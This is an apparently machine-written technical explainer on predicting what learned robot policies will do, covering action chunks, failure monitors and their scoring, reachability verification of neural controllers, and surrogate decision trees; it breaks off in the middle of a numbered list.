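# Predicting what a robot will do: policy analysis and real-time observation

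## Robot policies and what counts as a prediction

A robot's policy is the rule that turns what the robot senses into what it does. Engineers wrote this rule by hand for older industrial robots, and anyone who could read the program could say where the arm would be at a given second. In most current research robots, the policy is a neural network with millions or billions of learned numbers called weights, and nobody can predict the robot's behaviour by reading them as they would a program. People who share a room with such a robot, and the assessors who decide whether to allow it there, still want to know what it will do next. They can examine the policy itself or watch the robot operate and extrapolate.

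How far either method gets depends a good deal on what counts as a prediction, and researchers use the word for several different things. This section distinguishes them using the example of a mobile robot with an arm that clears a canteen table while people are still sitting at it, putting dishes in a washing-up bin and wrappers and scraps in the trash. The task is realistic. In *π0*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2024) tested a version with twelve objects, including awkward cases such as a chopstick lying on top of a piece of trash. Their company, Physical Intelligence, has since moved to a successor policy. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues) reports tests of it in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data.

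### From sensing to action

At each moment the sensors deliver an observation. For π0 this consists of two or three camera images, the instruction in words, and the angles of the robot's joints; π0.7 also receives up to six frames of history per camera, one second apart. The state is everything that is physically true at that moment, and the observation nearly always captures only part of it. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI*, a survey of the field, that an image can show a cup's shape without showing how heavy or slippery it is, or whether the gripper has hold of it. A reaching arm can also block the robot's camera from seeing a diner's hand, which is then missing from the observation although it is still part of the state.

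A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. Engineers usually start from a network that already relates pictures to text and train it further on recordings of robots at work. π0.7 has about 5 billion parameters, and *ScaleVLA* (2026) scales the design to 552 billion. General-purpose models can now control robots too. *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares them with trained robot policies on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 22.48% of the time with no task-specific training, while the best of the trained policies succeeded 19.34% of the time. Failure is still the usual outcome on hard tasks, which is one reason to want advance warning of it.

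Most VLAs do not compute one action at a time. They produce an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions, in a single computation:

$$A_t = (a_t, a_{t+1}, \ldots, a_{t+H-1})$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps. The robot executes the first part of the chunk, discards the rest and computes a new chunk from the latest observation. *PrT-Flow* (2026) describes this scheme in general form. In π0 and π0.7 a chunk has 50 steps. On robots that run at 50 steps per second, π0 executes 25 steps (0.5 seconds) before it computes a new chunk. On slower arms, which run at 20 steps per second, it executes 16 (0.8 seconds). During that time, no new camera image alters the commands, so anyone who can read the chunk as it leaves the network knows which commands the robot will receive until the next chunk is computed. The robot's motion could still differ from those commands, for example if a diner bumps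 the arm.

After that half second, the next chunk depends on new camera images, which reflect what the arm has done. If the arm has lifted a plate, for example, the images show the table without it. This cycle is called the closed loop. Gao and colleagues give the example of a gripper that closes without securing a cup. After the missed grasp, every later observation differs from those in a run where the grasp held. A rollout is a complete run of a policy on a task, real or simulated. The horizon of a prediction is how far ahead it reaches, in steps or seconds.

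### Which action, which path, which event

Someone who asks what the canteen robot will do may want to know its next action or the path its arm will follow over the next few seconds. Or they may only want to know whether a named event, such as a dropped glass or a collision with a diner, will occur within the prediction horizon.

We can predict the robot's next action by running the policy itself. The policy produces action chunk $A_t$ from observation $o_t$ with probability $\pi(A_t \mid o_t)$, and anyone with the weights and the observation can draw as many samples from this distribution as they like.

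Paths and events need more. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, state both as conditional probabilities over the future trajectory, meaning the whole sequence of states and actions still to come. With $S_t$ for the current state and $A_t$ now for the single current action, the path question over a horizon of $L$ steps is

$$P(A_{t+1}, A_{t+2}, \ldots, A_{t+L} \mid S_t, A_t)$$

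For the event question, let $g$ be a test that returns 1 at any step where the event happens and 0 elsewhere. The quantity wanted is the probability that $g$ returns 1 at least once:

$$P\Big(\bigcup_{k=1}^{L} \{g(S_{t+k}, A_{t+k}) = 1\} \,\Big|\, S_t, A_t\Big)$$

At 50 steps per second, three seconds of robot behavior gives $L = 150$, and π0 computes about six chunks in that time. In practice, predictors rarely have the full state $S_t$, so they condition on what they have, such as a log of observations or a view from across the room.

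Either question can be harder to answer than the other. In a constructed example in *Gaussian Distillation of Flow Policies* (2026), 128 rollouts begin at one point, split to pass an obstacle on either side, and then all head for the same goal, so a forecast can reliably give the destination but not the route. Conversely, if a robot arm will pass a centimetre from somebody's elbow, a path forecast accurate to two centimetres is very good by most standards but can't establish whether the arm will hit the elbow.

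### Why holding the policy is not enough

It is tempting to think that whoever has the weights has the robot's future. The trouble shows up as soon as one writes out the probability of a whole trajectory. Leaving chunks and memory aside, it is a product over time steps:

$$\prod_{k=t}^{T} P(o_k \mid s_k)\;\pi(a_k \mid o_k)\;P(s_{k+1} \mid s_k, a_k)$$

The policy file contains only the middle factor. The first factor describes what the sensors deliver in a given state, and the last describes how the world responds, such as whether the plate slips or the diner leans forward. Chung and colleagues, who compared predictors of agents' actions experimentally, also point out that the distribution of future actions cannot be computed directly from the policy because the future states are unknown. A perfect model of the surroundings would make this possible, but they call that impractical for most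 settings.

The middle factor is often random as well. Many VLAs generate a chunk by flow matching, which starts from random noise and shifts it in a few steps (ten in π0, four in *ScaleVLA*) towards a plausible sequence of actions. Different noise gives a different chunk from the same observation. *Online Evolution Strategy for Flow-Matching VLA Policies via Self-Supervised Trajectory Distribution Optimization* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) ran one pretrained policy repeatedly in the same scene, changing only the noise, and some runs succeeded while others failed. The chunks may differ only slightly at first, but each one changes the next observation, so the differences accumulate.

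This source of uncertainty can be removed. With the deterministic sampling method now common in robotics, the starting noise is the policy's only source of randomness. In *You've Got a Golden Ticket*, Patil, Biza and colleagues (2026) replaced that noise with a constant, chosen by search for each task, and success improved on 46 of 51 tasks. They wanted better performance, but the method is also useful for prediction, because an operator who fixes or records the noise makes the action chunk a deterministic function of the observation.

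Random sampling also doesn't guarantee varied behaviour. *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) reports experiments in which policies were trained to rotate a T-shaped block, with equal numbers of clockwise and counterclockwise demonstrations in every training batch. In all ten training runs, the finished policy rotated the block in the same direction in nearly all its rollouts, and the favoured direction differed from run to run. Someone who had studied the design and the training data would have predicted an even split, and a few rollouts would have shown that this was wrong.

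A robot's behavior also depends on where it works, because the same weights receive different inputs in different rooms. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which engineers trained or calibrated a system and those in which it is used. Its effect can be severe. *AnyCamVLA* (2026) cites tests in which changes of camera position cut success rates from over 90% to below 30%. The effect also varies across policies. In the results that *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) compares, sensor noise lowered π0's success rate by 14.8 percentage points and that of another VLA, OpenVLA-OFT, by 20.4, whereas altered lighting lowered the newer π0.5's by only 0.8.

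Success rates miss some of this because a robot can move differently and still finish the job. *IronMan* (2026) measures the motion directly. The experiment held the physical starting point and random seeds fixed and changed only the images, through camera angle, lighting, background texture or sensor noise. Two policies each executed a 32-step chunk without feedback, so the closed loop had not yet amplified any differences. Across 320 altered runs, the actions differed from those under clean images, though less for the policy designed to resist such changes.

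A distribution shift can degrade the predictor as much as the policy. A program trained to forecast spills in one canteen has learned from that canteen's tables, lighting and diners, so its forecasts may be less accurate in another.

### Prediction, explanation and safety

When a delivery robot fails to deliver a parcel, engineers can usually work out why, but *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) treats whether anyone could have anticipated the failure as the key question. A person can be able to explain a robot's behaviour or predict it without being able to do both. A forecaster may predict correctly from facts that never reach the policy, such as the hour and how full the canteen is, without knowing how the policy works. Someone who understands how the network picks a grasp may still fail to predict what the robot will do at noon because they don't know what will be on the table.

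The same paper describes six hypothetical self-driving systems, each with an average performance of 62.5%. One does badly on winding roads and another in fog, while two follow no pattern that a simple predictor can find. Predictability is useful because an operator can keep the first car off mountain roads but can't take a similar precaution with the last two. It doesn't guarantee safety, though, since a robot that knocks over every glass it approaches is easy to predict. A light, slow arm may be harmless even if its movements are hard to predict.

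Irreducible chance limits how accurate any forecast can be. If an event has a probability of 0.7 every time, the best possible forecast is 0.7, and its mean squared error (the Brier score) is still 0.21. Predictability also depends on the predictor and its data and computing power, so the claim that a robot is unpredictable is incomplete without a specified predictor.

### How researchers score predictions

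Many predictors in this field are failure monitors, programs that raise an alarm when a running robot looks likely to fail. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) gives the standard form, in which the monitor computes a single score from the observations and actions so far and raises the alarm once that score passes a threshold.

Suppose the canteen robot drops something in 50 of 1,000 rollouts. A monitor raises an alarm in 40 of those 50 and in 95 of the 950 rollouts where nothing falls. These counts give the following measures.

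| Measure | Meaning | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| True alarm rate (recall) | share of failures with an alarm | 80% |
| False alarm rate | share of successes with an alarm | 10% |
| Accuracy | share of all verdicts that are right | 89.5% |
| Balanced accuracy | mean of the share of failures caught and the share of successes left alone | 85% |
| Precision | share of alarms that are right | 30% |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 0.43 |

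A monitor that never raised an alarm would score 95% on accuracy, better than the actual monitor, but only 50% on balanced accuracy. This is a good reason to use balanced accuracy, which *ReAP* (2026), a study of failure monitors, reports. The monitor's precision is low, with seven in ten alarms false, even though the false alarm rate looks modest, because successes outnumber failures nineteen to one. Chung and colleagues warn that false alarms may lead people to shut down an agent that was not going to do anything wrong.

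Accuracy for action sequences depends on what counts as a correct prediction. Chung and colleagues give credit only when all of the next five actions are right. A predictor that gets each action right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would get all five right 59% of the time.

Choosing a threshold means balancing missed failures against false alarms. This is often done with conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets the threshold from past runs. ROC-AUC summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It can be calculated for whole rollouts or for single moments, and the results can differ. In *FailureSpot* (2026), the proposed monitor has the best overall ROC-AUC by moment for all three policies tested, but falls slightly behind on whole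 rollouts for one of them.

ROC-AUC can also mislead. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) reports that a simple monitor, based on how well successive action chunks agree, scored a perfect 1.000 over 500 complete episodes. Episode length revealed the outcome, because a robot that succeeds stops early, while one that fails continues until time runs out. A fairer test compares only runs that are still going at the same moment.

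Lead time is the time between a correct alarm and the event it warns of. It is often short. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) reports that, on a real robot running the VLA GR00T, failures occurred on average 3.8 seconds into the run when the robot got stuck, 4.9 seconds when it displaced an object, and 8.3 seconds for placement or insertion errors. An alarm that starts monitoring when the run begins cannot give more warning than that. If the robot may try again after a missed grasp, any choice of the failure point is arbitrary, so *VLA-FAIL* (2026) measures detection time from the start of the episode and counts a missed failure as detected at the end. Lead times from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

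### What each route needs

Policy analysis requires the network's weights, which let an analyst feed it any input, try to prove limits on its output, or run it in a simulator. Simulation also requires a model of the surroundings, which may be a learned world model that predicts how the scene changes after an action. Some methods also require the activations, the numbers the network computes between input and output. Chung and colleagues assume access to all of an agent's intermediate computations while it is running.

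Real-time observation can require much less access than policy analysis. A monitor like the one in *Progress Probes P²* needs a live log of observations and actions but not the weights, and a bystander can only watch the robot. The two approaches overlap, since a monitor that reads activations during operation belongs to both. Access usually depends on ownership. The manufacturer has full access, an outside assessor has what the manufacturer agrees to share, and the diner at the table can only watch the arm.

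## Proving what a neural controller can reach

An analyst who has a policy's weights can try to prove facts about the robot's future behavior rather than forecast it. The usual method is reachability analysis, which computes the reachable set, meaning all the states the robot could be in at a given time from any permitted starting state. The exact set is usually too hard to compute, so programs compute an over-approximation, which contains the reachable set and is usually larger. If the over-approximation never includes a state in which the arm touches a diner, the arm cannot touch a diner during the period analyzed, provided the analyst has described the robot and its surroundings correctly. Some robots also compute such sets while they run, to keep their distance from people.

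Most of this work concerns neural controllers, small policies whose input is a short list of numbers such as position, speed and heading. The methods are easiest to follow for these controllers, and the results show how far the methods are from handling a robot that works from camera images.

### Pushing a set through the loop

Besides the weights, the analyst needs a set of starting states, a set of unsafe states and a formula for the physics. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, write the formula as

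$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \big(F(x_t) + B\,u(x_t) + \epsilon_t\big)\,\delta$$

Here $x_t$ is the state, $F$ describes how the state changes without control, $u$ is the neural controller, $B$ says which parts of the state the controller acts on, $\epsilon_t$ is a disturbance of limited size, and $\delta$ is the length of a time step. The calculation then goes round a cycle:

1. Take the set of states the robot may be in now.
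2. Bound the controller's output over that whole set.
3. Put both through the formula to get a set that contains every possible next state.
4. Compare this set with the unsafe states, then start again from it, until the end of the horizon.

If no set contains an unsafe state, the verdict is "verified". If any set does, the verdict is only "inconclusive", because the over-approximation may have added the unsafe states even though the robot can never reach them.

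This happens even with a robot that moves along a line and has a single neuron for a controller. The neuron is a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which returns its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. The controller is $u = -\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and the physics is $x' = x + 0.5u$, where $x$ is the robot's current position and $x'$ is its next position. The robot starts somewhere in $[0, 1]$, and there is a wall at $-0.4$.

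For any position $x$ in $[0, 1]$, the controller outputs $-x$, so the next position is $0.5x$. The true reachable set is therefore $[0, 0.5]$ after one step and $[0, 0.25]$ after two. The robot moves towards zero and never comes near the wall.

Now suppose a program tracks only the smallest and largest value of each quantity. Over $[0, 1]$ the output lies in $[-1, 0]$. The lowest next position is then $0 + 0.5 \times (-1) = -0.5$ and the highest is $1 + 0 = 1$, which gives $[-0.5, 1]$. This overlaps the wall, so the result is inconclusive after one step even though the system is safe. The second step widens the interval to $[-1, 1]$. The error arises because the interval calculation combines an output of $-1$ with a robot at 0, but the controller outputs $-1$ only when the robot is at 1.

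A linear bound avoids this by keeping the output as a function of the position. The function $u = -x$ is exact on $[0, 1]$, and substituting it gives $x' = x - 0.5x = 0.5x$. The program computes $[0, 0.5]$ after one step and $[0, 0.25]$ after two, and verifies the robot.

It is hard for the program to recover precision it loses early. If it uses plain intervals for the first step and an exact calculation for the second, it starts the second step from $[-0.5, 1]$. At negative positions this controller outputs zero and the robot stays where it is, so the exact image of that interval is $[-0.5, 0.5]$. The position $-0.5$, which the robot can never occupy, stays in the computed range after every later step, even if the program calculates those steps exactly.

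### Linear bounds for a whole network

The one-neuron example was kind, because the neuron's input was never negative. In a larger network many neurons have an input range that straddles zero, and no single straight line then equals the ReLU. The program encloses it between two lines instead. For an input $z$ between $l < 0$ and $h > 0$,

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{h\,(z - l)}{h - l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

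Over $[-0.5, 1]$ the upper line is $\tfrac{2}{3}(z + 0.5)$. At $z = 0$ it gives one third, while the true value is zero, so the enclosure is correct but somewhat loose.

Linear bound propagation chains these enclosures from layer to layer to produce two linear functions of the input, one below the network's output and one above it. Slack comes from the straddling neurons, not from the weighted sums between neurons. Any $\alpha$ in the permitted range gives a valid lower line, so the program can adjust the slopes to tighten the final bounds. It can also do the arithmetic in parallel on a graphics processor.

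The physics also needs linear enclosures. For example, a wheeled robot's sideways movement depends on its speed multiplied by the sine of its heading, which isn't linear. Older programs often analysed the network and the physics separately, which loses some of the connection between them. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett's program, CLIPPER, puts linear enclosures of the physics into the same chain of calculations as the network.

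In its quick mode, CLIPPER reduces the reachable set to a box after each time step. This discards the relations between variables, much as the interval calculation above lost the relation between position and output. When the resulting bounds are too loose to settle the question, a slower mode carries the linear functions across time steps, expressing later states directly in terms of the starting state and the disturbances.

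### Splitting, and the worst case

When the bounds are still too loose, the program can divide the problem into parts and bound each one separately. This is branch-and-bound. Each part is either proved safe, refuted by a concrete counterexample, or divided again. In the one-neuron example, splitting the starting interval rescues even plain intervals:

| Method | After one step | After two steps | Verdict with a wall at −0.4 |
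|---|---|---|---|
| True reachable set | [0, 0.5] | [0, 0.25] | safe |
| Plain intervals | [−0.5, 1] | [−1, 1] | inconclusive |
| Plain intervals, start split into 2 | [−0.25, 0.75] | [−0.5, 0.75] | inconclusive at the second step |
| Plain intervals, start split into 4 | [−0.125, 0.625] | [−0.25, 0.5] | verified |
| Linear bounds | [0, 0.5] | [0, 0.25] | verified |

Two pieces are enough for one step but not for two steps. With pieces of width $w$, the lower end of the computed set after $k$ steps is $-kw/2$, so a longer horizon needs narrower pieces. Each additional state variable also multiplies the number of pieces. Four pieces per variable is trivial for a robot on a line, but a drone with 12 state variables would need almost 17 million pieces in total.

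A program can also split on a neuron, treating "input positive" and "input negative" as separate cases. In each case the ReLU is exactly linear, so its slack disappears. But each split can double the number of cases. The aircraft networks in *Reluplex* (Katz and colleagues, 2017) have 300 ReLUs each, and so up to $2^{300}$, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, on-off patterns. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes how, in the worst case, the Reluplex algorithm has to split on every ReLU before each remaining piece becomes a simple linear problem.

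Katz and colleagues also proved that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check whether a given input makes the network misbehave, but no known algorithm finds such an input quickly in every case. This result concerns the worst case, and real controllers are often far easier to check. Katz and colleagues proved several properties of their aircraft networks. When CLIPPER made its first pass over a controller with 500 neurons, only seven neurons had inputs that could be either negative or positive.

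General computer programs are even harder to verify. Rice's theorem (1953) states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given non-trivial property of behaviour, such as "never sends the arm into the wall". A program may run forever, and no general method can tell whether it will stop. A ReLU network does a fixed amount of arithmetic and then stops, so its verification is decidable, as *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (2020) notes. This means that an algorithm exists that always ends with the right answer, even if it takes far too long.

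Putting the network in a closed loop could bring the problem back, since a piecewise-linear rule applied repeatedly without limit can simulate any program. A finite horizon prevents this. Fifty steps of a controller amount to one larger network containing fifty copies of the original, and if the physics is also piecewise linear, the analyst again has a finite number of cases to check. If the physics includes sines and cosines, an exact answer may be impossible to compute, but the step-by-step over-approximation still finishes, though its result may be inconclusive. The proof covers only the time within the horizon, so a robot proven not to hit a wall for five seconds may still hit it in the sixth.

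### Working backward from the danger

The analyst can also start from the unsafe states and work out which earlier states lead into them. On the line with the wall at $-0.4$, a robot at a positive position moves to another positive position, and a robot at a negative position stays put. The only positions that lead into the wall are therefore already in it, so the backward set never grows. Since this set doesn't touch $[0, 1]$, the robot is safe at every future step.

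An argument this simple rarely works for real controllers, because running a network in reverse is difficult. A ReLU turns every negative input into zero, so an output of zero could have come from any negative input. In *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) state that no scalable algorithm computes the backward set directly, and they propose ways to approximate it.

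*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026), a fuller version of the same team's work, treats disturbances at length. Whether a robot starting from a given state ends up in the target set can depend on a disturbance such as a gust of wind. A state *may* reach the target set if at least one permitted disturbance leads there, and *must* reach it if every permitted disturbance does. To prove that a robot avoids a collision, the analyst needs the set of states that may lead to one, and can safely make that set too large. To prove that the robot arrives at its goal, the analyst needs the set of states that must lead there, and has to avoid making that set too large, since a wrongly included state would produce a false guarantee.

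FABRIC splits the horizon between forward and backward calculations, so errors accumulate over fewer steps in each direction. For a 20-step task, it runs 15 steps forward from the starting states and 5 steps backward from the goal or the unsafe region, then compares the sets where they meet. For a 50-step task, it runs 47 steps forward and 3 backward. It runs most steps forward because a backward step takes more computation. Proving arrival takes especially long because the program has to confirm each candidate "must" set with another forward calculation.

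### Twelve benchmark tasks

ARCH-COMP, an annual friendly competition among verification tools, compares them on a shared set of closed-loop systems with neural controllers. In September 2026, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett compared CLIPPER with five other programs on 12 task instances from the 2025 edition. CLIPPER solved 10, CORA 8 and immrax 7, while CROWN-Reach, OvertPoly and OVERTVerify solved 4 each.

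In four of the 12 instances, the required property is false, and a tool "solves" the instance by computing the reachable set. The property is true in the other eight, of which CLIPPER certified six and CORA five. The table gives the time in seconds that four of the tools took on these eight.

| Task | State variables | Hidden neurons | Horizon | CLIPPER | CORA | immrax | OvertPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
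| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 100 | 5 s | 0.5 | 60.4 | 10.0 | 12.0 |
| Cart with rotating weight | 4 | 300 | 20 s | 0.7 | 2.0 | 6.1 | 562 |
| Unicycle model of a car | 4 | 500 | 10 s | 79.1 | 13.3 | inconclusive | 3,941 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 192 | 3 s | 3.5 | inconclusive | 20.0 | not supported |
| Navigation, standard controller | 4 | 128 | 6 s | 865.1 | 265.1 | inconclusive | not supported |
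| Navigation, robust controller | 4 | 128 | 6 s | 105.5 | 7.4 | inconclusive | not supported |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 192 | 5 s | inconclusive | inconclusive | inconclusive | not supported |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 512 | 40 s | inconclusive | inconclusive | inconclusive | not supported |

CORA is faster than CLIPPER on the unicycle and both navigation tasks, and CROWN-Reach is faster on attitude control, taking only 2.4 seconds. Akinwande and colleagues think the shape of the sets explains CORA's advantage. CLIPPER reports each reachable set as a box aligned with the axes. When a vehicle turns, its set of possible positions turns too, so the box has to include corners the vehicle can't reach. CORA uses zonotopes, which can have sloping sides and so fit a rotated set better. But CORA's method takes a lot of computation when there are many state variables.

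No tool in the comparison solved the quadrotor or the docking task. The quadrotor task is to prove that a drone with 12 state variables settles at the right altitude within five seconds. The number of state variables alone doesn't explain the failures, because the docking spacecraft has only four and its dynamics are linear, while CLIPPER computed reachable sets for a 12-variable airplane over two seconds.

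The robots in the two navigation rows have the same physics, goal and network size, but engineers trained one controller to resist small changes to its input. CLIPPER verified that controller about 8 times faster than the standard one, and CORA did so about 36 times faster. Training therefore affects how easily we can predict a controller's behavior by proof.

These verdicts apply to simplified versions of the tasks. The original benchmarks use continuous time, but the comparison used fixed steps of between 0.05 and 1 second, so a proof covers the robot's state only at each step and not in between. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 competition, which kept the previous year's benchmarks in their continuous form. Its list differs somewhat from the 12 instances above and includes, for example, a system that keeps aircraft from colliding.

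The proofs also assume that the physical formulas are exact, so they would not cover a real robot whose wheel slipped on a wet floor. Most of the tasks allow no disturbance, and the unicycle task allows an error of at most 0.0001 in acceleration. The starting sets are also small. The navigation robot, for example, starts at rest inside a square 0.2 units wide, with its heading known exactly.

### From twelve numbers to a camera image

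The docking controller, the largest in this suite, has about 68,000 weights. π0.7 has 5 billion parameters, about 74,000 times as many. Sasaki and colleagues describe very large networks as an open challenge even for analysis of the network alone, without a closed loop.

Specifying the set of possible inputs is a separate problem. Eight numbers define a box of starting states for a unicycle, but a single colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and nobody knows how to define the set of images a camera in a canteen could produce. If the analyst lets every pixel vary over its full range, nearly all of the resulting images are noise that no camera would deliver, and the bounds on the robot's actions become useless. Many VLAs also take random noise as an input, which the analyst must bound too unless the operator holds it constant.

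The proof also needs a formula for the physics. Engineers can write a good one for a drone in open air, but for a canteen table it would have to cover sliding plates, wrappers that crumple and diners who reach for their glasses. If the model leaves out the diner's arm, the analyst can't define the unsafe set "touching the diner's arm". Attempts to bring proof to camera-driven robots therefore leave out different things.

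### Treating vision as a bounded error

Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, leave images out of the proof. They treat the vision network's output as the true state plus an error, $\hat{x} = x + e$, and assume a limit on the size of $e$. They then check whether any sequence of errors within that limit could cause the vehicle to fail.

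Let $\ell(x)$ be the distance from state $x$ to the nearest failure state, with negative values inside the failure region. For a fixed controller, the method computes

$$V(x,t) = \min_{e(\cdot),\, d(\cdot)} \;\min_{\tau \in [t,T]} \ell\big(\xi(\tau)\big)$$

where $\xi(\tau)$ is the state at time $\tau$ on the path that starts from $x$ at time $t$, and $d$ stands for physical disturbances. $V$ is the closest the vehicle comes to failure when everything uncertain goes as badly as possible. If $V$ is positive, the vehicle is safe from that state. The program finds $V$ on a grid of states by working backward from the end of the horizon, using a differential equation named after Hamilton and Jacobi.

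The Hamilton-Jacobi method gives a tighter result because it stores a value at each grid point instead of wrapping the states in boxes. In a test with a small rover, NNV, a popular tool, computed a set of possibly unsafe states that was 1.9 times as large as the Hamilton-Jacobi set for a horizon of half a second, and 3.2 times as large for 2.5 seconds.

The main example is an aircraft that taxis at 5 metres per second, steers by a camera on its wing, and must stay within 10 metres of the runway's centreline for 20 seconds. Lin and colleagues measured the vision network's errors on test images from a flight simulator, then set the error limit to cover a chosen share of them. The aircraft is provably safe with limits that cover up to 99.68% of the observed errors, but unsafe with limits that cover 99.7%. Because a difference of 0.02 percentage points changes the result, it is only as reliable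 as the test images, and a different airport or a low sun could easily shift the error distribution by more than that.

In the same work, simulations of a rover navigating in the dark missed many unsafe states that the Hamilton-Jacobi calculation found. The researchers simulated 10,000 runs from every state on the grid, with randomly drawn errors. The calculation also produced the error sequences that cause the crashes. These sequences push the rover the same way at every moment, whereas independent random errors tend to cancel out over a run.

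The method assumes a known formula for the vehicle's motion, and both vehicles here are simple ones that move at constant speed and can only turn. It also needs a grid, which at 100 points per variable requires a million points for three variables and would require $10^{24}$ for twelve.

### Replacing the camera with a generator

A second approach keeps the images in the proof but replaces the camera with a network that generates them. Cai, Fan and Bak did this in 2025 for an emergency braking system, which must stop a car before it hits a stationary obstacle. Their generator takes the distance to the obstacle, plus four small random numbers that represent variation in appearance, and outputs an image. The generator and the braking controller together form a single network whose input is only a handful of numbers, which bound propagation can handle.

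Researchers divided the possible combinations of distance and speed into 10,000 cells and tried to classify each one, using simulation to show that it was unsafe or a proof to show that it was safe. To gain precision, they analysed several control steps as a single network, but they could manage at most three steps, or 0.15 seconds of driving. For one version of the system, 3,868 cells remained unclassified.

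Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett then applied CLIPPER to those cells. In 120 hours on a high-end graphics processor, it proved 1,116 of them safe and left 2,752 unresolved. One of its three techniques does not analyze the network. The controller cannot command negative braking and drag always slows the car, so a car that is far enough away stops in time whatever the controller does. Such physical limits are worth checking first on any robot, because they hold for a policy of any size.

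The physical model here is two lines of arithmetic for distance and speed. The proof relies on a stronger assumption about the generator. It covers only the images the generator can produce, so it applies to a real car only if the real camera's images are among them or at least lead to the same braking. The proof doesn't cover a child on a bicycle or a reflection on a wet road unless the generator can produce such images.

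### Bounding only the last part of the policy

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training*, study the narrower question of how much a robot arm's commands change if someone knocks the camera slightly. They consider shifts of up to one millimetre along each axis and rotations of up to one degree about each.

Propagating a set through the whole vision network would take too much computation and give bounds too loose to be useful, so that network was frozen and its output compressed to 32 numbers. The set calculation covers only the small network that turns these numbers into an action chunk. Even in this small network, some standard components had to be replaced with ones that are easier to bound. The network was then trained both to imitate the demonstrations and to keep the computed set of possible actions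 narrow.

Such bounds are very loose for an ordinary network. The researchers compared the width of the computed set with the largest change in the action that a deliberate attack could find. The computed set was about 16 times as wide for the specially trained policy and more than 500 times as wide for policies trained by three other methods. These ratios are for a policy far smaller than a VLA, which suggests that the same calculation would yield nothing useful for a finished VLA.

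Huang and colleagues therefore offer a statistical guarantee. They took 200 simulated starting situations, drew a random camera shift for each, and recorded the largest change in any movement command. They set the limit at the second-largest of these 200 values, and a new situation of the same kind has at least a 99% chance of staying within it. On a task in which the arm puts a bowl in a drawer and closes it, the special training lowered the typical limit from 0.191 to 0.111, in the units of the robot's commands.

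This guarantee covers only the policy's commands, so it needs no formula for the physics. It limits how far a command can differ from the one the policy would have given with an undisturbed camera, but that original command may itself be wrong. It also doesn't limit where the arm goes over many chunks, as small differences feed back through the closed loop. The method doesn't yet suit every task. The specially trained policy reached the required success rate of 85%, both with and without camera shifts, on three of the ten tasks tried.

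### Guaranteeing the policy's own success rate

*To Do or Not to Do* (Ahmed, Akash and Begum, May 2026) uses neither a model of how the robot and its surroundings move nor the idea of an unsafe state. It defines an "execution guarantee" as the promise that a policy will achieve its best attainable success rate as long as the robot stays inside a certain region.

The method builds the region from the policy's demonstrations. It generates many poses near those the demonstrator used and gives each one two scores. The first measures whether the target object would be in the camera's view. For the second, the method renders what the camera would see from that pose, using a three-dimensional model of the scene built from the demonstration images. It then passes the rendered image through the policy's vision network and measures how closely the output resembles the outputs for the demonstration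 images. The region consists of the poses that score well on both.

The method for keeping the robot inside the region relies on a theorem that Mitio Nagumo published in 1942. Under the theorem, a moving point stays in a region if, whenever it is on the boundary, its velocity points inward or along the boundary. When a recovery controller detects the boundary, it changes the policy's command by the smallest amount that satisfies this condition.

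In tests with a real arm that sorted candy into a bin, two policies succeeded in 50 to 70% of runs on their own and in 82 to 87% with the recovery controller. The gain persisted when the researchers added unfamiliar objects or disturbed the arm in mid-movement. The guarantee covers only the claim that the arm stays in the region, which Nagumo's theorem supports on the assumption that the arm can move in any direction on command. The further claim, that a robot which can see and recognise its target will complete the task, rests on experiment, and 13 to 18% of runs with the recovery controller failed.

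The method also assumes that nothing blocks the view of the target unless it did so in the demonstrations, and it doesn't model whether a grasp will hold. The first assumption would fail many times during an ordinary lunch hour at a canteen table, where diners' arms can pass in front of the camera.

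## Reading a policy through extracted rules and internal activations

Inspectors can't prove how a camera-driven policy with billions of weights will behave, so they may settle for a readable account of it. The account may be a short set of rules that reproduces the policy's choices, or a description of what the activations inside its network represent. Either can look convincing and still be wrong, so the test is whether the account predicts what the robot will do in situations that weren't used to build the account.

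### Copying a policy into a decision tree

A surrogate policy is a simpler, readable policy trained to imitate a complex one. The classic form is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. A tree for the canteen robot's wheels might begin with "Is a person within a metre?", continue with "Is the aisle clear?" and end in "stop", "slow" or "fast".

The obvious way to build one is to record the network's choices and fit a tree to them. This works poorly in a closed loop. As soon as the tree makes a choice that the network would not have made, the robot enters a state that may be missing from the recordings, and the tree's next choice there is close to a guess. VIPER, a method that Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama published in 2018, collects data from those states too:

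1. Run the network and record each state with the action the network chose.
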